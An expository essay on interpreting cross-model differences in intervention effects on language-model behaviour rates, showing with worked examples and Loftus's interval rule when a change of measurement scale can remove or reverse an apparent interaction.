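# When cross-model differences in intervention effects are artifacts of the measurement scale

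## What is being compared, and on which scales

Developers can change how a language model behaves by training it further, adding an instruction to its prompt, or altering its internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Any such change is called an intervention. To see whether an intervention works, researchers run a set of test prompts with and without it and count how often some behaviour occurs, such as carrying out a harmful request. Many then repeat the test on a second model and report that the intervention works on one model but works less, or not at all, on the other.

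Reports of this kind are common. *MIRA* (2026), a benchmark of answers to medical questions in two languages, gave five models the same corrective prompt, subtracted each model's baseline score from its score with the prompt, and concluded that the effect was "model-specific rather than universal". *Alignment Backfire* (2026) used ratios instead. For Qwen, a family of Chinese models, an instruction that should have increased protective speech gave ratios of 0.99 in Japanese and 1.17 in English. The paper calls this "functional indifference", in contrast to the increase it found in Meta's Llama. Differences and ratios can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

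### Four rates and a difference of differences

A claim that an intervention affects two models differently uses four numbers, a baseline rate and a treated rate for each model. The baseline rate is the share of trials that show the behaviour without the intervention, and the treated rate is the share with it. In the invented case below, the behaviour is complying with a harmful request, so lower rates are better.

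| | Baseline rate | Treated rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 20% |
| Model B | 5% | 1.94% |

The effect in each model is the change along its row. An interaction is the difference between the two effects:

(treated A − baseline A) − (treated B − baseline B)

In percentage points, the difference between the two effects is −20 − (−3.06), or about −16.9. The intervention lowered model A's rate by about 17 points more than it lowered model B's.

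The formula gives the same result whether one subtracts along the rows first or down the columns, as Ding (2024) shows in the statistics textbook *Linear Model and Extensions*. So "the intervention does less for B than for A" and "the intervention narrows the gap between A and B" are the same claim. The gap here was 35 points before the intervention and is about 18 after. Two rates that both fall towards zero can hardly stay 35 points apart. A reader who therefore finds the second wording unremarkable has some reason to be wary of the first.

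Every measured rate also has sampling error, and an interaction combines the error from all four cells. Ding notes that the four variances add, so one cell with few samples can make the estimate imprecise however large the others are. The rest of this section treats the rates as exactly known, because the scale problem remains even without sampling error.

Nothing in the definition requires percentage points. One can first pass each of the four rates through some function g and then subtract:

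[g(treated A) − g(baseline A)] − [g(treated B) − g(baseline B)]

The function g is the scale. Taking g(p) = p gives percentage points back.

### The rate and the propensity behind it

A researcher who wants to know how many harmful answers an intervention prevents can compare rates directly, without converting them to another scale. If each model in the table receives 1,000 harmful requests, the intervention prevents 200 harmful answers from A and about 31 from B.

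Even so, the result depends on what one counts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries while deployed models process billions a day, so a behaviour too rare to show up in testing may still occur in use. One of their measures of risk is the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour, which is one minus the product of the chances that each query does not. For ten independent requests at the rates in the table, the chance of at least one harmful answer falls from 99.4% to 89.3% for model A and from 40.1% to 17.8% for model B. B now has the larger drop in percentage points, though neither model has changed.

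Other researchers want to measure the disposition that the rate reflects. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) treats a propensity such as risk aversion or sycophancy as a latent quantity, a position on a line that can't be observed directly and has to be inferred from behaviour. On this view, the 40% and the 5% depend partly on the test. More provocative prompts would raise both rates without changing either model. A comparison of how far safety training shifted two models' dispositions should not depend on how provocative the prompts were.

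Measurement of this sort has moved quickly into safety work. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted latent traits to the answers of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. In their model the chance that a given model passes a given test item is

P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ).

Here θ is the model's latent trait, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of passing rises as θ passes b. Unlike a raw pass rate, the estimate of θ stays on a common scale when different models answer different items. The fitted discriminations varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark, so the same shift in θ moves some items about ten times as far as others, even on the scale where the formula is a straight line. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) proposes making interventions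 part of the measurement by pushing a model along a scale from −3 to +3 with system prompts, scoring the answers, and estimating the propensity from the scores.

The latent reading requires that the measured behaviour become steadily more frequent as the propensity rises. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues show how this condition can fail. They imagine asking a model to choose between $10 for certain, $30 with a 50% chance and $500 with a 1% chance. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A reckless model takes the third and an over-cautious one takes the first, so the rate of correct answers rises and then falls as risk aversion grows. They model such items with a product of two logistic curves, one rising and one falling. Researchers cannot infer a change in propensity from the change in the rate of correct answers on items like these, but they usually can if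 they count the behaviour itself, such as taking the safe option.

Where the precondition holds, propensity is an increasing transformation of the rate, meaning a change of scale in which a higher rate always has a higher value. Such a transformation can stretch one part of the range and squeeze another, but it cannot turn a fall into a rise. All the scales below are increasing, so the intervention helped both models in the table on every scale, but which model it helped more can depend on the scale. The next section covers whether some increasing transformation would make the two effects equal.

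### The five usual scales

In the formulas below, p is a rate between 0 and 1, ln is the natural logarithm, and Φ is the cumulative curve of the standard normal distribution.

| Scale | g(p) | What a difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 100p | Change in the number of cases per hundred trials |
| Log ratio | ln p | Logarithm of treated rate ÷ baseline rate |
| Logit | ln(p/(1−p)) | Logarithm of the odds ratio |
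| Probit | Φ⁻¹(p) | Change in the normal quantile, in standard deviations |
| Complementary log-log | ln(−ln(1−p)) | Logarithm of the ratio of the two values of −ln(1−p) |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A rate of 40% means odds of 0.4/0.6, or two to three. An odds ratio is the treated odds divided by the baseline odds. The probit of a rate is the point on the bell curve's horizontal axis that has that share of the area to its left. The probit of 50% is 0, and the probit of 5% is −1.64.

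In machine learning, "logit" also means the raw score a language model gives each possible next token before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Softmax makes each probability proportional to e raised to the score, so the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the model has only those two options, this difference is the log-odds, which is the other meaning of "logit". *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures the effect of steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations, with a "logit-difference propensity metric". Researchers who report steering results in that unit have chosen the logit scale, perhaps without realizing they made a choice.

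The complementary log-log scale can be understood in terms of repeated attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1−q)ᵏ. Taking −ln of that gives k times −ln(1−q), and a second logarithm turns the factor k into an added constant, ln k. Ten attempts instead of one therefore move every model up by 2.30 on this scale. The scale is asymmetric, with its zero at a success rate of 63.2% rather than the 50% of logit and probit. Course notes from the University of Notre Dame recommend it mainly for rare outcomes.

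### Deriving logit and probit from a threshold

Logit and probit both follow from a simple account of how a hidden propensity produces visible behaviour. Rodríguez, in *Other Choices of Link*, describes it for binary data in general, and it applies directly to language models. Let η be the model's propensity, U a random disturbance that varies from trial to trial, and c a cutoff. The behaviour occurs whenever η + U exceeds c. For a language model, U would represent the randomness in sampling an answer and the differences in how strongly prompts elicit the behaviour.

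Write F(u) for the chance that the disturbance is at most u. The behaviour occurs when U is greater than c − η, so

p = 1 − F(c − η).

If the noise is symmetric around zero, 1 − F(−x) equals F(x), and the formula becomes p = F(η − c). Undoing F on both sides gives

F⁻¹(p) = η − c.

Now let the intervention move the propensity from η₀ to η₁ and leave the cutoff and the noise as they were. Subtract the baseline equation from the treated one and the cutoff drops out:

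F⁻¹(treated rate) − F⁻¹(baseline rate) = η₁ − η₀.

The right-hand side is the change in propensity, which the researcher wanted to measure. Computing it from the two rates requires F, the distribution function of the noise. If the noise is logistic, F(x) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ), so p/(1−p) = eˣ and F⁻¹(p) = ln(p/(1−p)), the logit. If the noise is normal with standard deviation 1, F is Φ and F⁻¹ is the probit. The reverse extreme value distribution gives the complementary log-log, but because this distribution is skewed, one has to invert 1 − F(−x) instead of F.

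Treating a logit shift as a change in propensity requires assumptions about both the shape and the spread of the noise. Four rates are not enough to determine the shape. As for the spread, Rodríguez points out that binary data identify only the ratio of an effect to the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose the intervention shifts the propensities of A and B by the same amount, but the noise in B's behaviour from trial to trial has twice the standard deviation. B's logit shift will then be half of A's, and a researcher who treats the logit as propensity will mistake this difference in noise for a difference in effect. Equal odds ratios mean equal changes in propensity only if the two models are equally noisy.

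Some evidence supports using log-odds to measure steering effects in language models. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) treats steering as a change in the prior odds a model gives to a concept, such as a psychopathic persona. By Bayes' rule, the final log-odds equal the prior log-odds plus a term for the evidence in the prompt, so a steering vector of a given strength should add the same amount to the log-odds whatever the prompt contains. Across five persona datasets, the fitted Bayesian model predicted Llama-3.1-8B's held-out answer probabilities with an average correlation of 0.98. This is good support for equal steps in log-odds within one model, but it does not show whether the same steering strength gives equal steps in two different models, which is necessary for a cross-model claim.

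### The same four rates on every scale

The table shows the invented case on each scale. Differences come from unrounded values, so their last digit may not match what the rounded figures give. The last column gives the treated rate at which B would have tied with A.

| Scale | Model A | Model B | Larger gain | B ties at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 40 to 20: fall of 20 | 5 to 1.94: fall of 3.1 | A | −15% (impossible) |
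| Log ratio | −0.92 to −1.61: fall of 0.69 (50% reduction) | −3.00 to −3.94: fall of 0.95 (61% reduction) | B | 2.5% |
| Logit | −0.41 to −1.39: fall of 0.98 | −2.94 to −3.92: fall of 0.98 | Tie | 1.94% |
| Probit | −0.25 to −0.84: fall of 0.59 | −1.64 to −2.07: fall of 0.42 | A | 1.28% |
| Complementary log-log | −0.67 to −1.50: fall of 0.83 | −2.97 to −3.93: fall of 0.96 | B | 2.2% |

The example is designed so that the two models tie on the logit scale. Model A's odds go from 0.667 to 0.25, an odds ratio of 0.375, and 1.94% is the rate, rounded to two decimals, that gives model B the same ratio.

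The last column is perhaps the most useful, because it shows that "no interaction" is a different hypothesis on each scale. It predicts a treated rate for B of 2.5%, 2.2%, 1.94% or 1.28%, depending on the scale. In percentage points its prediction is impossible, because a rate that starts at 5% cannot fall by 20 points. B's actual rate of 1.94% is better than the predictions of 2.5% and 2.2%, worse than 1.28%, and equal to the remaining feasible prediction.

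*Model dependence of statistical interactions for binary outcomes* applies the same exercise to real data, the share of San Francisco traffic stops in which police searched the vehicle. The share was 1.95% for women who were not Black, 3.83% for men who were not Black, and 7.27% for Black women. With no interaction, the share for Black men would be 9.2% on the percentage-point scale, 12.2% on the probit scale, 13.6% on the logit scale, and 14.2% on the log-ratio scale. The actual share was 15.6%, above all four predictions, so the finding of an interaction holds on each of these scales. If it had been 12.2%, an analyst could have reported a positive interaction by using percentage points, none by using probits, or a negative one by using logits or log ratios.

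The reversal can also occur with rates that were not chosen to produce a tie. Rohrer and Arslan (2021), in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, simulated a company where a mentoring programme cut the share of remote staff who quit from 4.5% to 1.1%, and the share of on-site staff who quit from 46.0% to 32.1%. The effect was larger for on-site staff in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4), but larger for remote staff as a relative reduction (76% against 30%) and in logits (1.46 against 0.59). They conclude that the choice of scale should depend on the decision being made. Comparisons in alignment research commonly have the same structure, with one model that often misbehaves and another that seldom does.

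The ratio also depends on which outcome one counts. The table for the invented case counted compliance, and the ratio of harmful answers showed a larger improvement for model B. If one counts refusals instead, A's rise from 60% to 80%, a factor of 1.33, and B's from 95% to 98.06%, a factor of 1.03, so A improved more. The complementary log-log scale reverses the ranking in the same way, with a change in refusals of 0.56 for A and 0.27 for B. On the percentage-point, logit and probit scales, swapping the outcome for its opposite only changes the sign of each effect, so the ranking stays the same.

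### Why an equal shift moves a middling rate most

The gap between the first row of that table and the third comes from the slope of the logistic curve. Write x for the logit, so that p = eˣ/(1 + eˣ). Differentiating gives

dp/dx = p(1 − p).

For a small step in the logit, a rate p changes by p(1 − p) per logit. This slope is largest at a rate of 50%, where it is 0.25, and shrinks towards zero as the rate approaches 0% or 100%. For model A, it is 0.24 at the baseline rate of 40% and 0.16 at the treated rate of 20%. For model B, it is 0.0475 at the baseline rate of 5% and 0.019 at the treated rate of about 1.9%. Both models fall by 0.98 logits, but over that fall A's rate drops by an average of about 20 percentage points per logit and B's by about 3.

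The percentage-point change produced by an odds ratio of 0.375 therefore depends on the baseline. It lowers a rate of 99% by 1.6 percentage points, 60% by 24, 40% by 20, 5% by 3.1 and 1% by 0.6. A researcher who tested models with those five baselines and compared percentage points would find that the intervention works in the middle and barely works at either end, even though the models differ only in their baselines. The same product p(1−p) appears when Fonseca Rivera and colleagues select test items, where, for a given discrimination, an item is most informative about a model that has an even chance of passing it.

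The slope is p on the log-ratio scale and p(1 − p) on the logistic scale. The factor 1 − p is close to 1 when the behaviour is rare, and Rodríguez notes that the complementary log-log is also close to the logit at low rates. The log-ratio, logit and complementary log-log values in the table are therefore nearly the same for model B, at 0.95, 0.98 and 0.96. They differ more for model A, at 0.69, 0.98 and 0.83, because A's rates are high enough for the factor to matter. When both models misbehave only a few per cent of the time, the choice among these three scales makes little difference.

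The probit curve looks almost the same as the logistic one. Ding calculates that when logits are divided by 1.7, the two curves differ by at most about 0.9 of a percentage point, which is negligible in the middle of the range. Rodríguez describes the two scales as almost linear functions of each other for rates between 10% and 90%. A model that went from 60% to 36% would have the same odds ratio as model A, and its probit shift would be 0.61 against A's 0.59, a difference too small to matter.

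In the tail, though, 0.9 of a point is a lot, nearly half of model B's treated rate. The logistic distribution has heavier tails than the normal, so its curve approaches zero more slowly, and a given number of logits far from the middle translates into fewer probits. For small changes, one logit corresponds to 0.63 probits at a rate of 50%, 0.51 at 10% and 0.37 at 1%. In the invented case, the 1.7 rule predicts a shift of 0.58 probits for both models, which is almost exactly right for A (0.59) but much too high for B (0.42).

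If an intervention shifts a model at 40% and a model at 5% by the same amount in logits, its effect on the first is about 40% larger in probits. The results differ only because the two scales correspond to different assumptions about the shape of the noise, and the choice of assumption matters most at the low rates that well-trained models tend to show.

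## Which differences a change of scale can remove

On the logit scale, the two effects in the invented case are equal. For some other sets of four rates, no scale can make the effects equal, because one model has the larger effect on every scale that keeps the rates in the same order. One can tell which situation applies from the order of the four rates alone. Psychologists worked this out decades ago for memory experiments, where they also had percentages and wanted to draw conclusions about something they could not see.

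### One forgetting experiment, four conclusions

In the standard treatment, *On interpretation of interactions* (1978), the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus imagines an experiment in which people try to recall something after 5 or 20 seconds, under two conditions that might differ, for instance, in how often they saw the material beforehand. Recall is better in the first condition. It declines with time in both, but by more percentage points in the second. A research report would probably conclude that people forget faster in the second condition.

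Loftus objects to that conclusion because forgetting is a loss of stored information, while the experiment records only how often people answer correctly. If better information always produces more correct answers, the data show that people hold better information in the first condition and lose some of it over time. But the inferred speed of the loss depends on the curve linking information quality to the rate of correct answers. Loftus drew four possible curves. The table replaces his drawings with formulas and uses invented recall rates, which fall from 90% to 80% in the first condition and from 70% to 40% in the second.

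| Quality, computed from the rate p | Loss in first condition | Loss in second condition | Faster forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.10 | 0.30 | Second |
| p² | 0.17 | 0.33 | Second |
| −ln(1 − p) | 0.69 | 0.69 | Neither |
| p/(1 − p) | 5.00 | 1.67 | First |

The units differ from row to row, so values can only be compared within a row. In every row, higher quality goes with more correct answers. In the last three, quality also has diminishing returns, so each extra unit adds less to the rate than the one before. A researcher who was sure of diminishing returns would still not know in which condition people forget faster.

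Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give an everyday example from Loftus. A driver who speeds up from 40 to 50 km/h shortens a 100-kilometre trip by 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14 minutes. The two changes are equal in kilometres per hour but unequal in minutes, and both units are valid.

Loftus called his paper "a new look at an old caveat" and credited Krantz and Tversky, who had made the point in measurement theory in 1971, and Bogartz, who had made it in developmental psychology in 1976. Bogartz had already published on it with Wackwitz in 1970. Their paper, *Transforming response measures to remove interactions or other sources of variance*, describes learners whose chance of error on trial n is 0.5aⁿ⁻¹ when their drive is low and 0.5bⁿ⁻¹ when it is high. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.8, the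 gap between the two groups is 13 percentage points on trial 8 and 4 points on trial 24, so an analyst would find an interaction between drive and practice. But ln(−ln(2p)), where p is the chance of error, equals ln(n − 1) plus a constant for each group, so the gap is the same on every trial when measured on that scale. Bogartz and Wackwitz concluded that the interaction indicates no psychological process, because a change of scale removes it.

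According to Loftus, experimenters who assume only that the curve rises can interpret an interaction if it is a crossover, meaning that the order of the conditions on one factor depends on the level of the other. To interpret any other interaction, they need to know more about the curve. Loftus offered no proof and invited readers to try their own examples.

### The interval rule

The proof treats each model's change from baseline to treated rate as an interval on a line from 0% to 100%. A scale stretches some parts of this line and squeezes others, and the size of an effect on that scale is the interval's resulting length. An increasing transformation can rescale any part of the line by any positive factor, but it cannot change the order of the points.

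If the intervention raises the rate in one model and lowers it in the other, no change of scale can make the two effects equal, because a rise stays a rise and a fall stays a fall on every increasing scale. *Interpretation of interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) gives a medical example of such a reversal. Among women of normal weight, those who had used a certain hormone replacement therapy had 1.54 times the risk of endometrial cancer of those who had not. Among obese women, the ratio was 0.67.

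Now suppose that both rates fall, and that model A starts higher than model B and ends lower. A's interval then contains B's, and one can cut A's fall into three pieces at B's two rates:

g(baseline A) − g(treated A) = [g(baseline A) − g(baseline B)] + [g(baseline B) − g(treated B)] + [g(treated B) − g(treated A)]

The middle piece is B's entire fall. The pieces on either side are positive for any increasing function g, so A has the larger effect on every increasing scale. The same argument works when both rates rise.

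The remaining case is a pair of effects with the same sign where neither interval contains the other. One model, say A, is then higher both before and after the intervention. If the intervals overlap, the shared part adds the same length to both effects on any scale, so it does not affect the difference between them. The rest of A's interval lies entirely above the rest of B's, so a change of scale can stretch the shorter piece and leave the other alone until the effects are equal. Stretching it further makes the smaller effect the larger one. Therefore, whenever a change of scale can remove an interaction, another change of scale can reverse it.

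| Model A | Model B | Intervals | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 10% | 45% to 38% | A contains B | Nonremovable, A larger |
| 40% to 20% | 5% to 1.94% | Apart | Removable |
| 60% to 30% | 40% to 15% | Overlap from 30% to 40% | Removable |

In the top row, A's fall is 40 percentage points, 2.20 logits or 1.28 probits, and B's is 7 percentage points, 0.29 logits or 0.18 probits. A's effect is about 6 to 10 times B's on the five usual scales. The rule guarantees that A's effect is larger, but not by how much, because a scale that stretched the range from 38% to 45% far enough would bring the ratio arbitrarily close to 1.

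The pair in the middle row is the invented case from the previous section. Stretching everything below 5% by a factor of about 6.5 (20 divided by 3.06) would make the effects equal, and the logit also makes them equal, using a smooth curve. For the overlapping pair in the bottom row, switching between two common scales reverses the result. A's fall is larger than B's in percentage points (30 against 25) but smaller in logits (1.25 against 1.33).

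Equal effects depend on the scale just as much as unequal ones. If one model falls from 40% to 30% and another from 20% to 10%, the effects are equal in percentage points, but in logits they are 0.44 and 0.81. A report that an intervention works equally well on two models should therefore state the scale, just as a report of a difference should.

Four different rates can fall in 24 orders, and the interaction is removable in only 8 of them. If the intervention lowers the rate in both models, as intended, the share rises to 4 of 6. These 6 orders are not equally likely. If model A starts at 40% and model B at 5%, A's interval can contain B's only if the intervention brings A below B's treated rate, making the worse-behaved model the better-behaved one. The interaction will therefore nearly always be removable when one model often misbehaves and the other seldom does.

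Agreement among the five usual scales is weaker evidence than one interval containing the other. In the San Francisco traffic stops described earlier, the search rate rose from 1.95% for women who were not Black to 7.27% for Black women, and from 3.83% to 15.6% for the corresponding groups of men. The rise was larger for men on all the scales compared there. But the two intervals overlap and neither contains the other, so some scale must reverse the order. The average number of stops per search, which is 1 divided by the rate, reverses it. This number fell from about 51 to 14 for women and from about 26 to 6 for men, a larger change for women. Like minutes per trip in the driving example, stops per search is easy to understand.

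### Lines that cross in only one of two plots

Loftus stated his rule in terms of plots, and a reader who applies it to a single plot can get the wrong answer. Model A, for example, goes from 50% to 10%, while model B goes from 45% to 38%. If the horizontal axis shows the two conditions, baseline and treated, with one line per model, the lines cross because A starts above B and ends below it. If the horizontal axis shows the two models, with one line per condition, the lines don't cross because the baseline rate is above the treated rate for both models. A bar chart that groups the bars by model has this second layout, so a reader can easily miss the crossover there.

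Lines can also cross only in the plot with the models on the horizontal axis. If A rises from 60% to 70% while B falls from 30% to 20%, the lines cross in that plot, but in the plot with one line per model they spread apart without touching. A change of scale can remove an interaction only if the lines stay apart in both plots. The interval rule covers both plots, because containment produces a crossing in the plot with one line per model and opposite signs produce a crossing in the other.

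*Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) gives an arithmetical check that requires no plot, and includes a proof by Geoffrey Iverson. The check uses the absolute values of three quantities, in percentage points: the intervention's effect averaged over the two models, the gap between the models averaged over the two conditions, and half the interaction. The interaction is nonremovable if half of it is larger than the smaller of the two averages. For the pair that goes from 50% to 10% and from 45% to 38%, the averages are 23.5 and 11.5 and half the interaction is 16.5, so the interaction is nonremovable. The invented case doesn't meet the condition, because its averages are 11.5 and 26.5 and half its interaction is 8.5.

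The paper's title refers to a less familiar consequence, that a change of scale can always remove the smallest of these three quantities, whichever it is. In the pair that passes, the smallest is the average gap between the models. A different scale could therefore change which model misbehaves more on average across the two conditions, but not which model the intervention affects more.

### How much stretching it takes

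An interaction counts as removable if some increasing transformation, however strange, removes it. Berrington de González and Cox think analysts should not always remove such interactions, because an interpretable scale matters more than additive effects. They note that taking the cube root of a measurement might make two effects equal, but few readers could interpret the result unless the measurement was a volume.

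The intervals also show roughly how much a scale must stretch some parts of the range relative to others to remove an interaction. If model A's baseline in the nonremovable example were 44% instead of 50%, A would go from 44% to 10%, while B would still go from 45% to 38%. B's interval would then extend one percentage point above A's, making the interaction removable. But a scale could remove it only by making the single point between 44% and 45% as long as the 28 points between 10% and 38%. None of the usual scales comes close. The logit moves the comparison further from a tie, because it makes a percentage point between 10% and 38% longer, on average, than one between 44% and 45%. A researcher could fairly call this difference robust if they specified the scales on which it holds.

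Partial knowledge of the curve also helps. Loftus showed that if the curve bends in only one direction, some interactions without a crossover become interpretable. This does not apply to S-shaped curves in general, because they bend upward in one half and downward in the other. But the logistic and normal curves bend only upward below 50%, so logits and probits stretch low rates more than rates near 50%. The log ratio and the complementary log-log do the same in that range. Suppose all four rates are below 50% and the model with the lower rates has the larger fall in percentage points, for instance 15% to 5% against 40% to 35%. Moving from percentage points to any of the other four scales can then only widen the difference, which here goes from 10 points against 5 to 1.21 logits against 0.21. This guarantee does not cover the invented case, where the model with the higher rates has the larger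 fall in percentage points.

Researchers who study wellbeing face the same difficulty with answers on a numerical scale, since nobody knows whether the step from 6 to 7 is as large as the step from 3 to 4. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) recommends that analysts routinely report whether their results hold under monotonic transformations of the outcome. Its tests suggest that people do not use such scales perfectly linearly, but could not establish the exact shape of the departure. Alignment researchers have a similar problem with propensities, but the check is easier for them, because with four rates they only need to put four numbers in order.

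### Claims about the rates themselves

Observed rates matter in their own right, for example to anyone counting the harmful answers that an intervention prevents. A reviewer made a similar point to Wagenmakers and colleagues, that it is worth knowing whether older people lose more of their learning than young people after a week's delay. The researchers agreed, and accepted interactions as statements about the observed data. The problem arises when a researcher assumes that the interaction also holds for the process behind the data.

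Berrington de González and Cox defend studying removable interactions. They argue that researchers who counted only nonremovable ones would have to wait for effects that reverse, which are rare, and would overlook differences that matter. In their lung cancer example, the estimated risk relative to people who neither smoked nor worked with asbestos was 21.7 for smoking alone, 10.2 for asbestos alone and 43.1 for both. Smoking thus added 20.7 to the relative risk of people without asbestos exposure and 32.9 to that of people with it, but it multiplied the first group's risk by 21.7 and the second group's by only 4.2. The intervals from 1 to 21.7 and from 10.2 to 43.1 overlap, so a change of scale can remove the interaction.

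The researchers who collected these data wanted to know whether asbestos workers needed special help to give up smoking. That depends on the number of cancers prevented, so the additive scale is the right one. On that scale, the risk added by smoking did not differ significantly between asbestos workers and people not exposed to asbestos. Berrington de González and Cox conclude that a special programme is unnecessary. This may be premature, since the confidence interval for the combined risk, 20.1 to 88.6, allows for a considerably larger benefit among asbestos workers. But they are right that the policy question determines the scale, and that the existence of other scales is no reason to leave the question unanswered.

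People easily confuse a statement about rates with a statement about the ability or disposition behind them. Wagenmakers and colleagues quote a study of repeated memory tests that found larger "increases in recall" for young adults than for older ones. The statement is true if "recall" means the share of items that people wrote down, but the data do not support it if "recall" means the ability to remember, because the interaction is removable. Terms such as "compliance" and "robustness" are ambiguous in the same way in reports on language models, where they can refer to a percentage on a benchmark or to a disposition of the model.

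Even when the measured outcome is what matters, the scale problem remains for anyone who wants to explain that outcome. Garcia-Marques and colleagues imagine a 5-kilometre race whose runners register either a week or three months ahead and run either alone or with a friend. Registering early adds two training runs a week and having a friend adds one, regardless of the other factor. The runners' times are 30 minutes (late, alone), 25 (late, with a friend), 23 (early, alone) and 22 (early, with a friend). A friend therefore saves late registrants 5 minutes and early registrants 1. Although these times are measured perfectly, it would be wrong to infer that friends motivate late registrants more, because a friend adds one run a week for both groups and extra training has diminishing returns. Likewise, an operator can correctly report that an instruction prevents more harmful answers from one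 model than from another, and still be wrong to conclude that the first model gives the instruction more weight.

### Whether researchers know the rule

Thirty-three years after Loftus's paper, Wagenmakers and colleagues checked how far psychologists had taken it into account. They reviewed all 88 articles in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging*, none of which cited Loftus, and found 66 significant two-by-two interactions. They classed 4 as nonremovable, 20 as removable and 42 as borderline, meaning nonremovable only if two of the conditions were exactly equal, which is hard to establish.

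They also gave 100 people, mostly psychology students and faculty, a questionnaire describing three invented experiments, with a plot of each. It asked whether they agreed with a conclusion about the underlying mental process. In one version, a Dr Doyle finds that the share of words recalled drops more for young adults than for old ones as the delay grows, and concludes that delay affects young adults' long-term memory more. Respondents agreed with such conclusions about as often when the interaction was removable as when it was borderline. When they explained their answers, only 4 of the 100 recognized the removable interaction as removable. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues explain in *Accompanying Materials for “On the Interpretation of Uninterpretable Interactions”* that they marked these explanations generously, giving credit for any mention of a possible nonlinear relation between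 concept and measurement.

Both surveys are small. The articles come from one year of one journal, which the team chose because they expected research on ageing to contain many interactions. The articles did not report enough tests for 31 of the 66 interactions, so the team classified those from the plots. The respondents were a convenience sample from the psychology department of the University of Amsterdam and a seminar on formal models in psychology. Seminar attendees probably know more about measurement than most of their colleagues, so the true share who recognize a removable interaction could be lower than 4%. Neither survey covered machine learning. Still, they give reason to doubt that peer review catches the mistake, since an accessible paper on the subject had been in print in the field for three decades.

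### When the rates are only estimates

The interval rule applies to true rates, but researchers have only estimates. Loftus notes that sample means can form a crossover when the population means do not, and vice versa. A claim that one interval contains another therefore needs a statement of uncertainty separate from the one for the interaction.

Suppose A's drop from 50% to 10% and B's drop from 45% to 38% were measured with 100 independent trials in each cell. The interaction is 33 percentage points with a standard error of about 9, which is strong evidence that the effects differ in percentage points. Containment also requires that A's true baseline is higher than B's and that A's true treated rate is lower. The treated rates differ by 28 points with a standard error of 5.7, which is strong evidence that A's is lower. The baselines differ by only 5 points with a standard error of 7. If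 the true baselines were equal, A's measured baseline would still be at least 5 points higher about one time in four.

So these data would establish the interaction in percentage points, but not that it is nonremovable. To claim containment at the 5% level, a researcher can test each of the two orderings at 5% and require both to pass. This needs no correction for multiple tests, because if containment is false, at least one ordering is false, and a false ordering passes its test at most 5% of the time. At the observed rates, the baseline test would need about 540 trials per cell to pass. Researchers who give both models the same prompts may need fewer, because they can compare the models prompt by prompt.

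When the effects have opposite signs, the researcher has to establish the direction of each one instead. The hormone therapy data meet this standard because the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk is entirely above 1 among women of normal weight (1.20 to 1.99) and entirely below 1 among obese women (0.49 to 0.91).

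## When the intervention appears to do nothing in one model

Many reports claim that an intervention works on model A and not at all on model B. Taken literally, this claim avoids the scale problem. Suppose B's rate is 5% with and without the intervention, while A's rate falls from 40% to 20%. B's effect is g(5%) − g(5%), which is zero for any function g. A's effect is g(20%) − g(40%), which is negative on every strictly increasing scale, meaning one that always gives a higher rate a higher value. No such scale can make the two effects equal, so the interaction is nonremovable.

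The two models' effects are guaranteed to differ on every increasing scale only if B's effect is exactly zero. If B's rate falls from 5% to 4.99%, some increasing scale makes that fall as large as A's, although none of the five usual scales comes close.

### Borderline nonremovable interactions

Loftus counted interactions in which one effect is exactly zero as nonremovable. In a plot of such an interaction, the two lines touch without crossing. Wagenmakers and colleagues moved these interactions to a separate category, borderline nonremovable, because a researcher has to establish from data that the effect is exactly zero. They also reasoned that without this category, a researcher could obtain a "nonremovable" interaction simply by including a condition so easy or so hard that nothing could change the results there.

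It is also implausible that an intervention has exactly zero effect on a language model. Adding an instruction changes the model's input, which changes the next-token probabilities at least slightly. If a researcher always takes the model's most probable answer on a fixed set of prompts, the counts with and without the intervention can match exactly, but they may not match on other prompts.

How much it matters that B's effect is exactly zero depends on where B's rate lies. Suppose A falls from 40% to 20% while B stays near 30%. Both of B's rates lie between A's, so the interaction is nonremovable even if B's rate moved a few points in either direction. The researcher only has to show that B stays within A's range, which takes far less data than showing that B does not move. If B's rate lies outside A's range, for instance at 5%, even a small undetected drop in B could make the interaction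 removable.

### Significant in one model and not in the other

When researchers conclude that an intervention does nothing, they usually rely on a test that failed to reach significance. Suppose they give each model in the invented case 200 requests with the intervention and 200 without it. Model A gives 80 harmful answers without the intervention and 40 with it, and model B gives 10 and 4. A's rate falls by 20 percentage points (standard error 4.5), which is highly significant. B's rate falls by 3 points (standard error 1.8, p about 0.10). Researchers would report that the intervention works on A and has no significant effect on B, although the estimated effects are nearly equal in logits, at −0.98 and −0.95. The 95% confidence interval for B's odds ratio runs from 0.12 to 1.26, so the data are compatible with anything from an 88% cut in the odds of a harmful answer to a 26% increase.

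The correct way to check whether the effects differ is to test the difference between them, but the result still depends on the scale. On the logit scale, the difference is 0.03 with a standard error of 0.64, which is no evidence that the effects differ. In percentage points, it is 17 with a standard error of 4.8, which is strong evidence that they do.

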